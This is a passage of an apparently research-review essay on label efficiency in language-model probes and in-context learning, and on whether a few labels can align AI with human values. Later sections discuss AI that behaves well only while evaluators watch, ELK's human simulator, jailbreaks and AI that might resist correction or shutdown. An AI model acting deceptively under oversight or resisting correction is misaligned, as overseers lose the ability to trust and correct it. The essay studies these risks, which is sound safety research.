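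The laws were still useful for choosing between more labels and a larger model. In one case, a probe on the 7B model had an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels. The laws predicted that reaching the target of 0.13 would take 14,900 labels on the 7B model or 7,230 on the 14B one. Wu and Wei compared the options by multiplying model size by the number of labels, which reflects the computing required. The product was slightly lower for the larger model, and the measurements confirmed this. The laws gave the correct choice in 33 of 45 such cases, compared with 26 for the best of the simpler rules. When expert labels are the main expense, the larger model looks even better.

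### Differences between families and probes

The same laws fitted all five families, but with very different constants. The table is for truth with the CC++ probe.

| Family | Effect of doubling model size on the floor | Half-gain size at 8B | Best-fitting exponent of size in the half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | × 0.76 | 140 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 | × 0.79 | 440 | 0.16 |
| Ministral 3 | × 0.93 | 510 | 0.11 |
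| OLMo 3 | × 0.89 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | × 0.86 | 1,200 | 0.51 |

At the same size, Qwen3.5 needs about an eighth as many labels as Qwen2.5 to get halfway to its floor. By the square-root law, a Qwen2.5 model would have to be about 70 times as large to need as few labels. So how a model was trained can matter as much as how large it is. If the square-root law held exactly in every family, the last column would always be 0.5. It clearly varies, although the estimates are imprecise for families with only two to four sizes.

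Training a model to be an assistant has a similarly large effect. When Wu and Wei fitted the last-token probe to the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5, the constant *B* fell from 281 to 16 with instruction training, again an extrapolation below the smallest training set. This strengthens the suspicion that assistant training, and not just size, helped GPT-4o-mini in Mallen and Belrose's comparison with Llama 3.

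The last-token probe starts improving with fewer labels than CC++ but improves more slowly. To describe this, Wu and Wei replaced *H*/(*H* + *D*) with 1/(1 + (*D*/*H*)^*g*), where *g* was 0.61 for truth on Qwen2.5. Covering 90% of the distance to the floor then takes about 37 times the half-gain size, compared with 9 times when *g* = 1. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than that of CC++. CC++ overtook it at around 10,000 labels on the three largest models and around 30,000 on the smaller ones. The simpler last-token probe is therefore the better choice when only a handful of labels are available. Because the half-gain size depends on the probe, it is hard to interpret unless the probe is named.

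### Do cheap and expensive concepts gain equally?

If larger models mainly improved on concepts that already needed few labels, those concepts would need even fewer, while the others would still need many. The six tasks allow a rough check, since their half-gain sizes differ by a factor of 30. In the table, *B* is the half-gain size at one billion weights, and all figures are for CC++ on Qwen2.5.

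| Task | *B* | Effect of doubling model size on the floor | Best-fitting exponent of size in the half-gain size | Labels for an error of 0.2, 1.5B | Labels for an error of 0.2, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 111 | × 0.88 | 0.33 | 780 | 34 |
| General harm | 112 | × 0.75 | 0.32 | 210 | 32 or fewer |
| Sycophancy | 1,326 | × 0.75 | 0.28 | 1,700 | 280 |
| Jailbreak | 2,135 | × 0.87 | 0.40 | 12,000 | 540 |
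| Policy violation | 2,388 | × 0.89 | 0.12 | 23,000 | 1,100 |
| Truth | 3,427 | × 0.86 | 0.51 | 11,000 | 480 |

The square-root law assumes that a larger model reduces the number of labels needed by the same proportion for every concept. The freely fitted exponents differ between concepts, but they don't consistently rise or fall with the number of labels a concept needs. Truth needs the most labels and has the largest exponent, 0.51, while policy violation needs the second most and has the smallest, 0.12. These exponents imply that, from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the half-gain size falls by a factor of about 13 for truth and less than 2 for policy violation. The rank correlation between *B* and the exponent is only 0.2, and six tasks are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

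The gains are more even when measured by the number of labels needed to reach a fixed error. Going from the 1.5B model to the 72B model cut that number by a factor of 21 to 23 for four of the tasks, including the ones that needed the fewest and the most labels. For sycophancy, the factor was only 6. The sycophancy dataset contains only facts that a 0.5B model already judged correctly, so the larger models' extra knowledge may have been less useful.

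When the 0.5B model is included in the comparison, the concepts that need the most labels show the largest reductions, 800-fold for jailbreaks and about 80-fold for prompt injection. This is mostly because 0.2 is close to the lowest value the smallest model reaches on jailbreaks, so the reductions don't show that size helps hard concepts most.

Policy violation is the closest of the six concepts to an unusual target, because its label depends on how a particular clause is worded. It also gained the least from model size by most measures, and on Gemma 4 doubling the model's size lowered its floor by only about 3%. That might mean size does little for artificially defined concepts. But Wu and Wei think this task's labels are noisier than the others', since they mix human votes, listed categories and the judgements of language models, and noise would also flatten the curve. All six concepts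 are common topics in text about AI safety, and none resembles a private rule such as preferring poems that mention the sun.

### Minimal pairs remove the competition

These laws describe how many labels a concept needs when almost no other concept competes with it. The two-concept model also accounts for interference from a competing concept. Suppose the salient concept *s* is the topic of a text and the intended concept *t* is whether it is true. Both texts in a minimal pair have the same *s* and opposite values of *t*. If the training set contains both texts from each pair, the average of *s* × *t* is exactly zero, so the interference term is also zero and the labels only have to overcome the noise.

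Suppose a larger model doubles the strength of every concept relative to the noise. The number of labels needed to overcome noise falls by a factor of 16. The number needed to overcome interference, (*a*/*b*)⁴, doesn't change, because *a* and *b* both double. So a model could follow Wu and Wei's laws exactly without getting better at choosing between concepts.

The datasets contain some patterns that compete with truth as an explanation of the labels. Wu and Wei held out whole types of fact for the test set, so a truth probe that learned something specific to, say, birthplaces would do badly. This may be part of the reason a truth probe needs so many labels. A few accidental cues also remained. One type of fact in the test set was a person's first name, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi". The spelling reveals whether such a statement is true, and a classifier that used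 only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on these statements.

By contrast, Wu and Wei found that a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 ordinary, publicly available safety datasets. With 32 labels, the CC++ probe on the 7B model had a median AUROC of 0.90. The probe may be picking up vocabulary, so the small number of labels doesn't show that the model represents harm very clearly.

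Larger size also helps with competition between concepts only if the intended concept gains strength relative to the others. The larger student models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, which suggests that this sometimes happens. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments with prompts.

### Labels that contradict their own names

A prompt can swap the names of two labels, so that every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", and the model has to continue the pattern. The swap doesn't change which reviews are grouped together. A model that already distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones therefore needs only one bit of information, whether the names are swapped, and a single example supplies it. If dozens of examples don't change the model's answers, it must be very strongly biased towards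 the ordinary meaning of the words.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class with swapped labels on six tasks. They scored answers by the original labels, so a model that fully adopted the swap would score close to 0%. Small models mostly answered as they had before the swap. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell to about the level of guessing. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, fell to 31%, and text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

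When the labels were replaced with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and large models benefited more from extra examples. On one test of whether a sentence implies another, the 8B and 62B versions of PaLM did no better than chance, while the 540B version did much better. Larger models therefore seemed better both at learning a mapping from labeled examples and at abandoning a familiar one.

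Later results suggest that size alone doesn't remove the difficulty of overriding a label's familiar meaning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested models with 40 to 70 billion weights, using as many examples as the prompt could hold. Their accuracy on swapped labels rose well above guessing but levelled off clearly below their accuracy on ordinary labels. Meaningless labels took more examples to learn than ordinary ones but fewer than swapped ones. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to swap sentiment labels on financial news than to adopt a persona.

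It is also unclear how large a model must be to override the meaning of labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot do so. That conclusion relies heavily on counting answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion. With eight examples whose labels were swapped, an 8B Llama model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, so it followed the examples about half of the time. The much larger GPT-3 reached roughly the same level with 32 examples.

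*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion weights learned swapped labels on some tasks, and that their learning curves had the same general shape as the other models'. The ability therefore doesn't appear suddenly at some very large size, although the results from 2023 seemed to suggest that it does.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the clearest comparison of sizes, because their four models all belong to the Qwen3 family. Each prompt had twelve examples of a natural distinction, such as animals against food, and appeared once with the ordinary label words and once with the words exchanged. They measured how strongly the model preferred the label that the examples called for, as a difference in log-probability. Call this margin *M*₁ for ordinary labels and *M*₂ for exchanged ones. Then

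*R* = (*M*₁ + *M*₂)/2 and *P* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂)/2,

where *R* is the part of the margin that follows the examples and *P* is the part that follows the meaning of the words.

| Qwen3 base model | *P*/*R* | Margin with exchanged labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 0.92 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 0.88 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 0.73 | +1.05 |

The influence of the examples and the influence of word meaning both grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster. At 0.6B the two cancelled out. At 8B the average margin corresponded to odds of nearly three to one in favour of the examples. Word meaning still had 73% as much influence as the examples, so the larger model remained biased toward the familiar reading.

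Gao and Gao then removed attention heads one at a time to find which were involved. Some heads reduce the influence of word meaning, and their combined effect rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, along with the margin on exchanged labels. Four models are too few to show that these heads cause the trend, but the heads are a plausible mechanism for it.

Further training can change this balance without changing the model's size. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM models trained to follow instructions never did better than guessing on swapped labels, even at 540 billion weights. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored this ability by fine-tuning such models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, although none of that training used swapped labels. In Gao and Gao's more recent 4B model, instruction training multiplied both *R*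 and *P* by about 2.5, which left their ratio about the same. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) shows that fine-tuning does much better than a prompt on swapped labels, when a task is worth the effort of changing the weights.

In all these experiments, every example contradicts the rival concept. The experiments therefore test whether a model abandons that concept when all the evidence is against it, but not which concept it uses when the labels fit both.

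### Correct labels that fit two rules

A public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse produced a good test of that. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten examples with correct answers. In all ten, good bets win money and bad bets lose it, so "the bet had a positive expected value" and "the person won" both fit every label.

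In the test question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and he happens to win. The bet loses 46.70 dollars on average, so the right answer is no, but a model that has learned "the person won" will output yes.

Small models answered roughly at random. From around 10²² training operations, models began to do worse than chance, because they could now use the rival rule and tended to use it. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. The largest PaLM model also recovered. As models became more capable, they got better at finding the rival rule before they got better at rejecting it. Results up to GPT-3.5 would therefore have supported the opposite conclusion from results that included GPT-4.

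Other tasks from the contest gave an instruction that conflicted with a familiar fact or phrase. One redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. In every model family tested, the largest model did worse on such questions than the smallest. Another asked for a quotation ending in an unexpected word, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. This trend appears to be the reverse of the swapped-label results, but those models saw 32 consistent examples, which is much more evidence than one sentence of redefinition. Adding examples improved the trend on most of the tasks, but larger models still did worse on a few, such as redefinition with DeepMind's Gopher models. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and McKenzie and colleagues warn against extending such trends to larger ones.

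*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theory that could explain both patterns. Its analysis suggests that smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while larger ones cover more features and so are more easily distracted by noise. In the two-concept model, this would bring *b* closer to *a*. A weak intended concept would then need fewer disambiguating examples to overcome a strong rival. But other weak concepts would also gain strength, and some of them would fit the labels too. Warstadt and colleagues' results show that the amount of pretraining can also shift these preferences, so comparisons between models of different sizes need to hold it fixed or account for it.

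McKenzie and colleagues think the largest models recover on tasks like Hindsight Neglect because they can infer the task from the instructions and rely less on the particular examples. The ten labels fit the two rules equally well, whatever the model's size, but each question asks whether the person made "the right decision", and that phrase points to the expected value for anyone who understands it.

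## Can a few labels point a system at what we want?

Most of the experiments so far had narrow targets, such as true statements or harmful requests. Some AI researchers hope that a few labels could also reach a much larger one. If a capable model already represents what people want, a modest amount of feedback might be enough to direct the model towards it. This hope depends on five premises:

1. The pretrained model represents the intended target.
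2. It does so simply enough for a few labels to reach the target.
3. The labels are consistent with the target.
4. No rival that fits the labels as well is more salient.
5. What the model learns from the labels governs its behaviour in new situations.

All five have to hold at once. If each had an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%.

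### Alignment by default

John Wentworth gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He asked whether AI would end up aligned with human values if developers carried on as they were, and estimated the chance at about 10%.

Wentworth begins with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could use those values as a target without knowing which patterns of molecules correspond to them. He calls this correspondence the embedding of values in the model. He thinks any model that predicts people well enough must contain their values somewhere, so the hard part is pointing to them.

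The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. But neural networks trained for prediction often have a simple embedding of "tree", such as one neuron or one direction in the activations. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference at the other end of the forest, because noise in between wipes out their influence. A predictor with limited computing power can't track every molecule, so it does better with summaries.

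"Human" is a natural abstraction too, and Wentworth expects humans to "have values" in roughly the way trees "have branching patterns". He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

Feedback then has to select that embedding. Any data about what people want is a proxy for their values, since it records what raters said or clicked. With enough clean data, a learner would end up modelling the rating process itself. Wentworth hopes the data will be noisy enough to fit real human values about as well as they fit the process that produced them. A learner that starts from a pretrained model can then score well by using its existing embedding of values, and may never switch to modelling the raters, even though that would score better.

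The data must therefore be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal how people collected it. Wentworth warned that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He expected most training objectives to fail, because even a little data would distinguish them from human values, but thought developers might find a workable one by trial and error. Given a simple embedding, he put the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such an embedding gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate. He halved the overall estimate for the long term, when the first aligned systems would have to help align their successors.

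He later narrowed the claim in the comments. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. His quick test for a natural abstraction was whether people can usually work out what someone means from a few examples, without a definition. This tests label efficiency with people as the learners, and he thought human values obviously passed. A reader objected that people can also feel they have grasped something impossible, such as a voting system with every desirable property.

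### Few labels, many observations

A reviewer in the comments restated the argument in terms of learning theory, without assuming that the AI is a neural network. The AI receives a long stream of observations to predict, and only occasionally a label. If the rule behind the labels takes many bits to describe from scratch, learning it from labels alone takes many labels. But the rule may have a short description in terms of the process that generates the observations. In that case, the AI can learn most of what it needs from the observations, and needs fewer labels. The reviewer was confident that someone could make this rigorous, but did not give a proof.

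The Occam bound from earlier gives an idea of the possible saving. With an error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits needs about 7,000 labels. If a predictive model reduces the description to 30 bits, about 240 are enough. (The numbers of bits are invented, since nobody knows how long a description of human values would be in either case.)

The reviewer still thought Wentworth was too optimistic. Good features reduce the number of labels needed, but never to zero, and the learner still needs some assumption about how the labels relate to people's values. If it assumes every rating is a correct report of what someone values, a better representation will not fix that assumption.

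### Do models represent values simply?

A model trained on human text almost certainly represents moral concepts in some form, because people often write about right and wrong. But as one commenter pointed out, a model could be good enough at physics and engineering to be dangerous without representing human values at all. Another commenter predicted that two networks trained on different data would often disagree about whether borderline cases, such as petrified or plastic trees, count as trees. Similarly, two models that agree on ordinary moral cases could disagree on strange ones.

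*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) is the best recent test of whether moral concepts are easy to reach. It applied Internal Coherence Maximization, the label-free method described earlier, to four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The first benchmark was 2,024 items sampled from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." For every model, the method's labels agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time, about as often as models fine-tuned on human labels did. Without the method, the 8-billion-weight Llama model did little better than guessing.

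On the second benchmark, ETHICS, the method helped more with everyday judgements of right and wrong than with utilitarian questions. On everyday judgements, it raised the same Llama model's score from 65% to 86% and a Mistral model's from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, the scores rose only from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues think that weighing consequences is inherently harder. But these questions ask which of two similar events is more pleasant, for example whether a game of hide-and-seek was nicer because a little brother giggled or because it wore him out for a nap. The scores may be low mainly because the events are so similar, rather than because the questions are utilitarian.

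These results support the premise for ordinary morality, with large reservations. ETHICS excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed, and those are the cases where "what is right" is hardest to specify. The prompts also named the concept, with words such as "wrong" and "reasonable". And ETHICS was public years before these models were released, so their training data may have included some of the answers.

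A third test shows how one moral question can involve two concepts. Models judged statements that a group of people has a certain right, such as equal pay, and a denial counted as social bias. Pretrained models erred on 12% of the statements, and the label-free method on 4%. All the models made fewer errors when the statement said that the group *should* have the right. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. Another possible reason is that the models take "have the right" as a question about the law in practice, and in many countries the accurate answer is no.

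### Representations that resemble people's

A few labels can specify a target only if the model extends them to new cases as people would. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested how much this depends on the model's similarities matching people's judgments. People rated how moral 50 short actions were and how similar each pair was. A simulated agent then repeatedly chose from ten actions at a time and received a noisy version of the chosen action's moral rating as its reward. The agent's representation was a fixed table of similarities taken from a language model, which it used to predict similar rewards for similar actions.

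For two rated actions that are equally similar to a new one, the prediction has a simple form:

predicted rating = *c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂)/(1 + *d*),

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known ratings, *c* is the new action's similarity to each rated one, and *d* is the similarity between those two. Suppose stealing sweets and stealing a bicycle are both rated −1, with *d* = 0.6. If the table gives shoplifting a similarity of 0.7 to both, the agent predicts −0.88 and avoids it. If the table gives 0.1, the agent predicts −0.13 and may well try it, although it has seen exactly the same ratings.

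Across about 20 language models, agents earned more reward and took fewer actions that people rated as immoral when the model's similarities were closer to people's. This held both during learning and when agents chose among 25 actions they had never tried. The pattern largely held for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, but human-like similarities gave no clear advantage on new actions when the judgement was how difficult an action is. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

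In a simulation with artificial moral scores, they gradually corrupted the table of similarities. Performance fell steadily, and beyond a certain point the agents did worse than one that used no similarities at all, so a poor representation can be worse than none. The uncorrupted table came directly from the moral scores, though, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much a good representation can help.

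They also ran a control in which the reward was the number of characters in an action's description. Human similarities were no longer the best choice, and a table based on length worked well for that reward but not for learning values. So a human-like representation makes targets easier to learn when they follow the way people group things, but there is no reason to expect the same help with other targets.

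### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Human raters make mistakes, so their labels will never match the target perfectly. How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are predictable. A simple calculation quantifies Wentworth's window.

Suppose the intended concept takes *T* bits to specify within the pretrained model and the rival, "what the raters will say", takes *R* bits. The raters get a share *e* of labels wrong in a way that the rival predicts perfectly. Someone who describes *n* labels with the intended concept must also record which ones are wrong, so the total is *T* + *nH*(*e*) bits, where

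*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

With the rival, the total is *R* bits for any number of labels, so a learner that prefers the shortest description will choose the intended concept only while *n* is below (*R* − *T*)/*H*(*e*). The learner also needs at least about *T*/(1 − *H*(*e*)) labels to identify the concept.

| Intended concept (bits) | Rival (bits) | Labels wrong | Fewest labels | Most labels |
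|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 5% | 42 | 594 |
| 30 | 200 | 20% | 108 | 235 |
| 30 | 35 | 5% | 42 | 17 |

In the last row there is no window, because the learner finds the rival before it has enough labels to identify the intended concept. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them and there is no upper limit. Noise in the data creates such a limit only if it has a pattern that the model can easily represent.

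Real raters' mistakes do have such patterns. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) expect systematic errors to remain in feedback, and their main example is sycophancy. If raters reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a short rule that explains many labels. They expect these errors despite describing a hope that feedback could be close enough to human values that the simplest fit is the intended behaviour. In support of that hope, they cite the success of strong models trained on weaker models' labels.

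Their remedy is to tell the model about the raters. Each training prompt describes who is judging and with what bias. After training, the prompt describes an ideal judge instead, in the hope that the model will extend the pattern. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles with four known slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When asked for unbiased writing, the original model was even-handed 82.0% of the time. This fell to 49.8% after training without the descriptions and to 64.8% after training on the same articles with them, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop.

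The other experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a Qwen model had to say whether it was correct. When the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned *s*, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When prompts stated how suggestible the judge was, the trained model accepted 21.6% of users' wrong answers under a prompt describing a strict judge. Without such prompts, it accepted 47.9%. The results varied widely, and three of nine training runs did not overcome the model's original sycophancy.

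The sums are an easier test than they look. Whenever *s* was below 1, honesty already received more reward than agreement, so training had rewarded honest behaviour and the model only had to extend it to stricter judges. The method also requires developers to know the raters' bias well enough to describe it, which they can do for sycophancy but not for errors that nobody has noticed.

### The human simulator

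Pessimists sometimes argue that so many rules fit any training data that a developer would need great luck to get the intended one. Critics reply that the result depends on which rule the learner's inductive bias favours. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined that question in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for a system with more knowledge than its supervisors.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on scenes they fully understand, but later they need honest answers about scenes they don't, such as one where a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or made the camera show a false picture.

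Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds where the diamond is according to the predictor and puts the answer into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. The two give the same answer to every question that people can answer correctly, so error-free labels cannot distinguish between them. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, as explained earlier.

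A disambiguating example here is a scene that fools viewers but has a correct label. A person can create one by secretly tampering with the camera and then labeling the result. Such labels rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer careful enough to check for every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could help people understand and label still harder scenes, but a reporter could then simulate a person with assistants. As long as the predictor has learned something that nobody can yet explain, some version of the human simulator fits all the labels.

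Inductive bias could still favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but a preference for simple rules may not be enough. The translator seems simpler because it only has to map between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But that mapping can grow as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, while the simulator's size depends only on how people think. Finding "the diamond", for example, takes more work if the predictor represents atoms than if it represents solid objects. For a large enough predictor, the simulator could become the simpler of the two.

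Christiano and colleagues see more promise in favouring the translator by penalising the time a reporter takes, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, but they leave open whether this would work. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another approach, rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can defeat this by using that state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit what is visible.

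Christiano and colleagues show that good labels alone don't guarantee a direct translator, but they don't show that a human simulator is likely. They reject a training strategy as soon as they can think of one plausible case in which it fails, and they found it plausible at first sight that simple training would produce the direct translator. The experiments by Canavan and colleagues described earlier make the worry more concrete, because most methods tracked the political leaning of statements when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

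A commenter raised the same problem for Wentworth's argument. A model that predicts people well will have a concept of human values, but also concepts of what various groups say about values. If the labels come from what people say, those other concepts will fit the labels better, and the more of them there are, the more likely one of them is to fit best. Wentworth agreed, and said this was the reason for his 10–20% estimate and why he expected alignment by default to fail even if human values have a simple embedding.

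The commenter tentatively suggested removing the model's concepts of what people say before training on the labels. Labels for these concepts are easy to collect, because a person's answer is always a correct label for "what this person would say", even when the answer is false. But these concepts overlap heavily with the concept of what is true, so removing them could damage that concept too.

### Recognising a target and pursuing it

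A model might identify good outcomes perfectly and still not try to bring them about. One commenter argued that a pretrained model is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it predicts text and has no goal of doing what its creators want. On this view, being able to recognise errors in its feedback doesn't make a model try to correct them. If later training turns the model into an agent, that training has to supply the goal.

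A system would first learn the concept of human values as part of its model of the world, where it helps predict people. A system with a different goal could use the same concept to work out what its evaluators want to see, and behave well while they are watching. It would get the same feedback as a system that pursued human values. Wentworth replied that a system is unlikely to end up with a slightly wrong version of a natural abstraction. His critic accepted this but pointed out that it does not rule out deception, since the deceptive system has the right concept and uses it for another purpose. Wentworth also considered deception the main danger, though he was mostly thinking of systems selected through trial and error for looking good.

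Using a classifier to choose actions also exposes its rare mistakes. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is good, and a classifier approves every good plan and one in 1,000 of the others. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it approves about ten bad plans for each good one, so a system that searches for approved plans will choose a bad one about 91% of the time. A system that searches for the highest score could do even worse if the top-scoring plans are ones that exploit the classifier's errors.

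Some evidence suggests that concepts elicited without labels can shape behaviour. Alizadeh and colleagues trained a reward model starting from 4,000 examples that their method had labelled, then used it to train a chatbot. The chatbot won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with a reward model based on human labels. But giving better replies to prompts falls far short of acting dependably in unfamiliar situations.

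Learned behaviour can spread too far or not far enough. As described earlier, fine-tuning on bad medical advice made models misbehave on unrelated subjects, so a few thousand examples can govern behaviour in new situations, though not necessarily in the intended way. Jailbreaks are the opposite failure, where a model does what its developers trained it to refuse. A reply to Wentworth from February 2026 counts them as evidence against alignment by default. They do show that refusal training may not carry over to unusual inputs, but a jailbreak can also work by disguising a request so that the model doesn't recognise it as harmful.

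### Do unusual targets get relatively dearer?

Larger models usually need fewer labels for common human concepts, but a target that hardly appears in human text might not benefit as much. Suppose that, as models grow, the number of labels needed falls from 100 to 10 for a common concept and from 10,000 to 5,000 for an unusual one. The unusual concept then needs 500 times as many labels as the common one, up from 100 times.

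The ratio matters most when the common concept also fits the labels. In the two-concept model, the number of labels needed to overcome this interference is (*a*/*b*)⁴. If a larger model doubles the strength of the common concept and leaves the unusual one unchanged, the unusual target needs 16 times as many labels as before. The direct translator may be a case of this, because its dictionary could grow with the predictor while "what a person would say" stays the same size and becomes easier to represent.

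But pretraining on text can also help a model learn a concept it has not met in arithmetic. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested whether small models based on the GPT-2 design can discover the number zero, and found that pretraining on language can make them learn new mathematical concepts faster. Text does contain ideas related to zero, though, and the researchers ask whether the models had transferred the idea of "nothing".

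Many unusual targets are also combinations of common ones. A commenter on Wentworth's essay observed that neither brains nor image networks seem to have a concept for "a head or a thumb but no other body part". Nobody would learn that rule from three pictures of heads. But a model that recognises each body part separately could learn it from a few examples of each, or from a description of the rule. If larger models need fewer labels to learn the parts, they should also need fewer to learn the combination.

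The few measurements available don't settle the matter. In Wu and Wei's scaling experiments, the concept closest to an artificial one gained least from size by most measures, but its labels were probably also the noisiest. In the results from Alizadeh and colleagues, the label-free method's score on utilitarian questions, the hardest kind of moral question, rose from 60% with the 8-billion-weight Llama model to 82% with the 70-billion-weight one. Its score on questions about duty and justice rose less, from about 80% to 94%, partly because scores near 100% have less room to rise. Accuracy without labels is also only an indirect guide to how many labels a concept needs.

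Accepting correction is one proposed example of an unusual target. The intended rule might be that an AI lets authorised people change it or switch it off, even when it judges that they are mistaken. Human text contains plenty of deference, but people usually admire it only when the order is reasonable. A likely alternative is therefore "accept correction when it is justified", which fits every example in which the person is right. To tell the two rules apart, the labelled examples must include cases where the person is wrong and the AI should still comply. These are relatively easy to label, because the labeller only has to check whether the person had the authority, not who was right. It is harder to know whether a system that learned the rule from such cases would follow it when the stakes were high.

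Truth is harder to specify with a few labels when human opinion is wrong. "True" is one of the most common concepts in text, but on these questions most of the text supports what people believe instead. When only some people are wrong, models can do well without good labels, as in the blog-post experiment by Wen and colleagues. When everyone is wrong, the labels that distinguish truth from opinion have to come from another source, such as an experiment, a proof that a computer can check, or a forecast whose date has passed.
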